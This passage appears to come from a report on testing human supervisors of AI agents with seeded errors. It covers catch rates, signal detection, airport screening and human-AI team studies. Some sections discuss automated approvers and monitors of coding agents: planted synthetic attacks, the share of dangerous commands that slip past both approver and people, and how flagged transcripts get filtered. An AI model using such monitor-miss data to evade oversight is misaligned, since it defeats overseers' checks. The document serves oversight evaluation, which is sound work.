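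Even a range this wide can be enough to decide whether to supervise the agent. If a missed error wastes five hours, the earlier formula gives about 5.3 minutes of human time per invoice at a catch rate of 38%, and 3.9 minutes at 62%. Without supervision, the figure is 6 minutes, so supervision saves time at either end of the range.

The test is much worse at measuring progress. If training raised the supervisor's catch rate from 50% to 75%, two tests of 60 errors each would usually show the improvement. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would require almost 400 errors in each test.

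A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence that a supervisor catches nearly all errors. A supervisor who misses one error in five still has an 11% chance of catching ten out of ten. If a supervisor catches all n errors in a test, her true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For sixty errors, that is 5%. The rule is less accurate for small tests, and for ten errors the limit is roughly 26% rather than 30%. To show that she misses fewer than 1%, the company would need to test her on about 300 errors without a single miss.

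The catch rate also needs to be read alongside the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can catch more errors just by rejecting more of everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical illustration in which staff who are out of practice catch 21.5% of errors when they reject 5% of correct work. If they reject 20% of correct work, they catch 50.6%, although they are no more skilled. Signal detection theory separates skill from suspicion with the measure

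d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Both of Gan and Gan's results give a d′ of about 0.86. If the invoice supervisor catches 50% of errors and rejects 2% of correct invoices, her d′ is 2.05. A colleague who catches 70% but rejects 20% of correct invoices has a d′ of only 1.37, and would hold up about 39 good payments a day instead of 4.

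The company can't tell from a low score alone why the supervisor missed errors, so it may want to run a second round of tests. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing an ordinary request with one that explicitly asks for an audit. If the supervisor catches half of the errors in normal work but nearly all of them when she knows that a batch contains some, she has the knowledge but isn't using it. More time might help her a lot, but more training in tax rules probably wouldn't.

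### What airports have learned

Airports have tested their staff this way for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the introduction in the United States of Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional images of guns and other threats into X-rays of real bags and records how screeners respond. Clinical laboratories in the United States must similarly process test samples alongside real patients' samples, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The regulator knows the results of the test samples, but the laboratory does not.

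Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that scores on seeded errors reflect a real ability to detect errors.

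But the scores overstated the screeners' ability. Screeners detected around 90% of the inserted images by the end of the period, while the average success rate in the covert tests was 79%. An earlier study had found that about a third of the images at one airport looked unrealistic. Screeners may also have come to recognise images they had seen before. Similarly, if an accounts department inserts the same fictitious supplier every month, the clerk will soon be able to pass the test by remembering the name.

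A company that trains its reviewers on past mistakes can keep some of those mistakes for the test, to see whether the reviewers also catch errors they haven't seen. Apollo Research took a similar precaution when it tested Anthropic's automated approver by planting synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. It hid one set of attacks from Anthropic and, after Anthropic had strengthened the approver, used that set to check whether the improvement extended to unfamiliar attacks. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the approver missed fell from 12% to 7%.

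Seeding also makes errors more common, and people are better at spotting things they see often. The airport inserted a threat into 2.9% of its X-ray images, although real bombs and guns are extremely rare. The distortion is smaller for the invoices, because the agent already gets 2% wrong and two seeded errors a day raise the share to about 3%. If the company seeded all 60 errors in one day, about a quarter of the invoices would be wrong, and the supervisor would soon be suspicious of every invoice.

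Whether this distortion matters depends on whether the seeding continues after the test. Airports insert threats permanently, partly to keep screeners alert, so the higher frequency is a normal part of the screeners' job. If a company seeds errors for six weeks and then stops, its supervisor may become less careful, and the test results may overstate how well the supervisor catches errors afterward. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate real performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

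The airport data also suggest caution about judging individuals. It took about 100 images per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than luck. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% if a score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images. Sixty seeded invoices are enough to judge the supervision roughly, but not to decide which of two clerks deserves a bonus.

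### What a person adds to another check

Many companies will have both an automated check and a supervisor, and want to know what the second contributes. For this, the errors that each one catches matter more than the two separate catch rates. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers allows such a comparison, because the published counts give the full overlap between the people and the automated approver by subtraction:

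| | Approver blocked it | Approver allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The approver alone caught 89.0% of the commands. Adding a person to answer every prompt would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

If people and the approver had missed commands independently, the expected number missed by both would be about 100 (910 × 116 / 1,053), but both missed 110. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the approver blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. This difference is probably not due to chance, though that is harder to judge if the experimenters used only a few different commands. A likely explanation is that the commands the approver missed also looked more harmless to people.

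The gain was so small mainly because the testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, too few to add much to any check, and less because of the overlap. If their mistakes had been fully independent of the approver's, they would have caught about 16 of the approver's misses instead of 6, and the combined rate would still have been only 90.5%.

In office work, a shared source of information may cause more of the overlap. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or assumptions. If the automated check and the clerk both compare a payment with the company's supplier list, both will miss an account number that is wrong on the list. The clerk would add more by checking the account against the signed contract.

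A company should also test its supervisor with the automated checker switched off, because the checker may one day fail. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. Its staff get no routine practice, so detection drops to 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, detection drops from 86.8% to 75.0%. These figures come from a model, not a real organisation. A test that always includes the checker would miss this kind of drop.

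### When the person sees only the doubtful cases

The 5.2% comes from people answering a stream of mostly harmless prompts. A person who sees only the few cases that the approver marks as doubtful might do much better, since a larger share of them would be dangerous. If the approver had marked half of its 116 misses as doubtful, and an unhurried person had caught half of those, the combined catch rate would have been 91.7%.

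A supervisor can't catch errors that never reach her, so an automated approver has to flag the work it is unsure about. Agents also differ in how much human help they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system may have needed less review because it was better at identifying its own mistakes.

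A seeded-error test should therefore insert the errors before the automated check and count how many get past both the software and the person. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them after further filtering. A test that started with those 50 would not measure how many errors the monitors or the filters had missed, even if the reviewers caught every error they saw.

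### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments on people and AI working together give some idea of what to expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone:

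| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the studies show the pattern. The AI alone was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, much as a supervisor does.

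These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, but the same researchers' newer analysis doesn't support the idea that the problem is fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that a human and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). That figure comes from the 171 results, out of 1,955, that included the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

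In the new analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This supports giving the clerk the disputed invoices and the agent the routine ones, rather than having her approve everything, though the finding is only a correlation.

Defenders of supervision can reasonably object to the overall result because many of these experiments score accuracy, which counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed error. The invoice agent alone is right 98% of the time. If its supervisor catches half of its four daily errors and wrongly holds 2% of the correct invoices, she stops two bad payments but delays about four good ones, so accuracy falls to 97%. The company would still be better off if a delay takes a few minutes to fix and a bad payment takes five hours.

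Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies in which people who could steer an agent got better results than the agent did alone. But steering an agent towards what one wants is different from noticing its silent errors, and most of those went unfixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Most experiments on oversight also use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, according to Dhanorkar and colleagues. A company can get more relevant evidence by testing its automated check alone, its supervisor alone and the two together on comparable sets of seeded errors.
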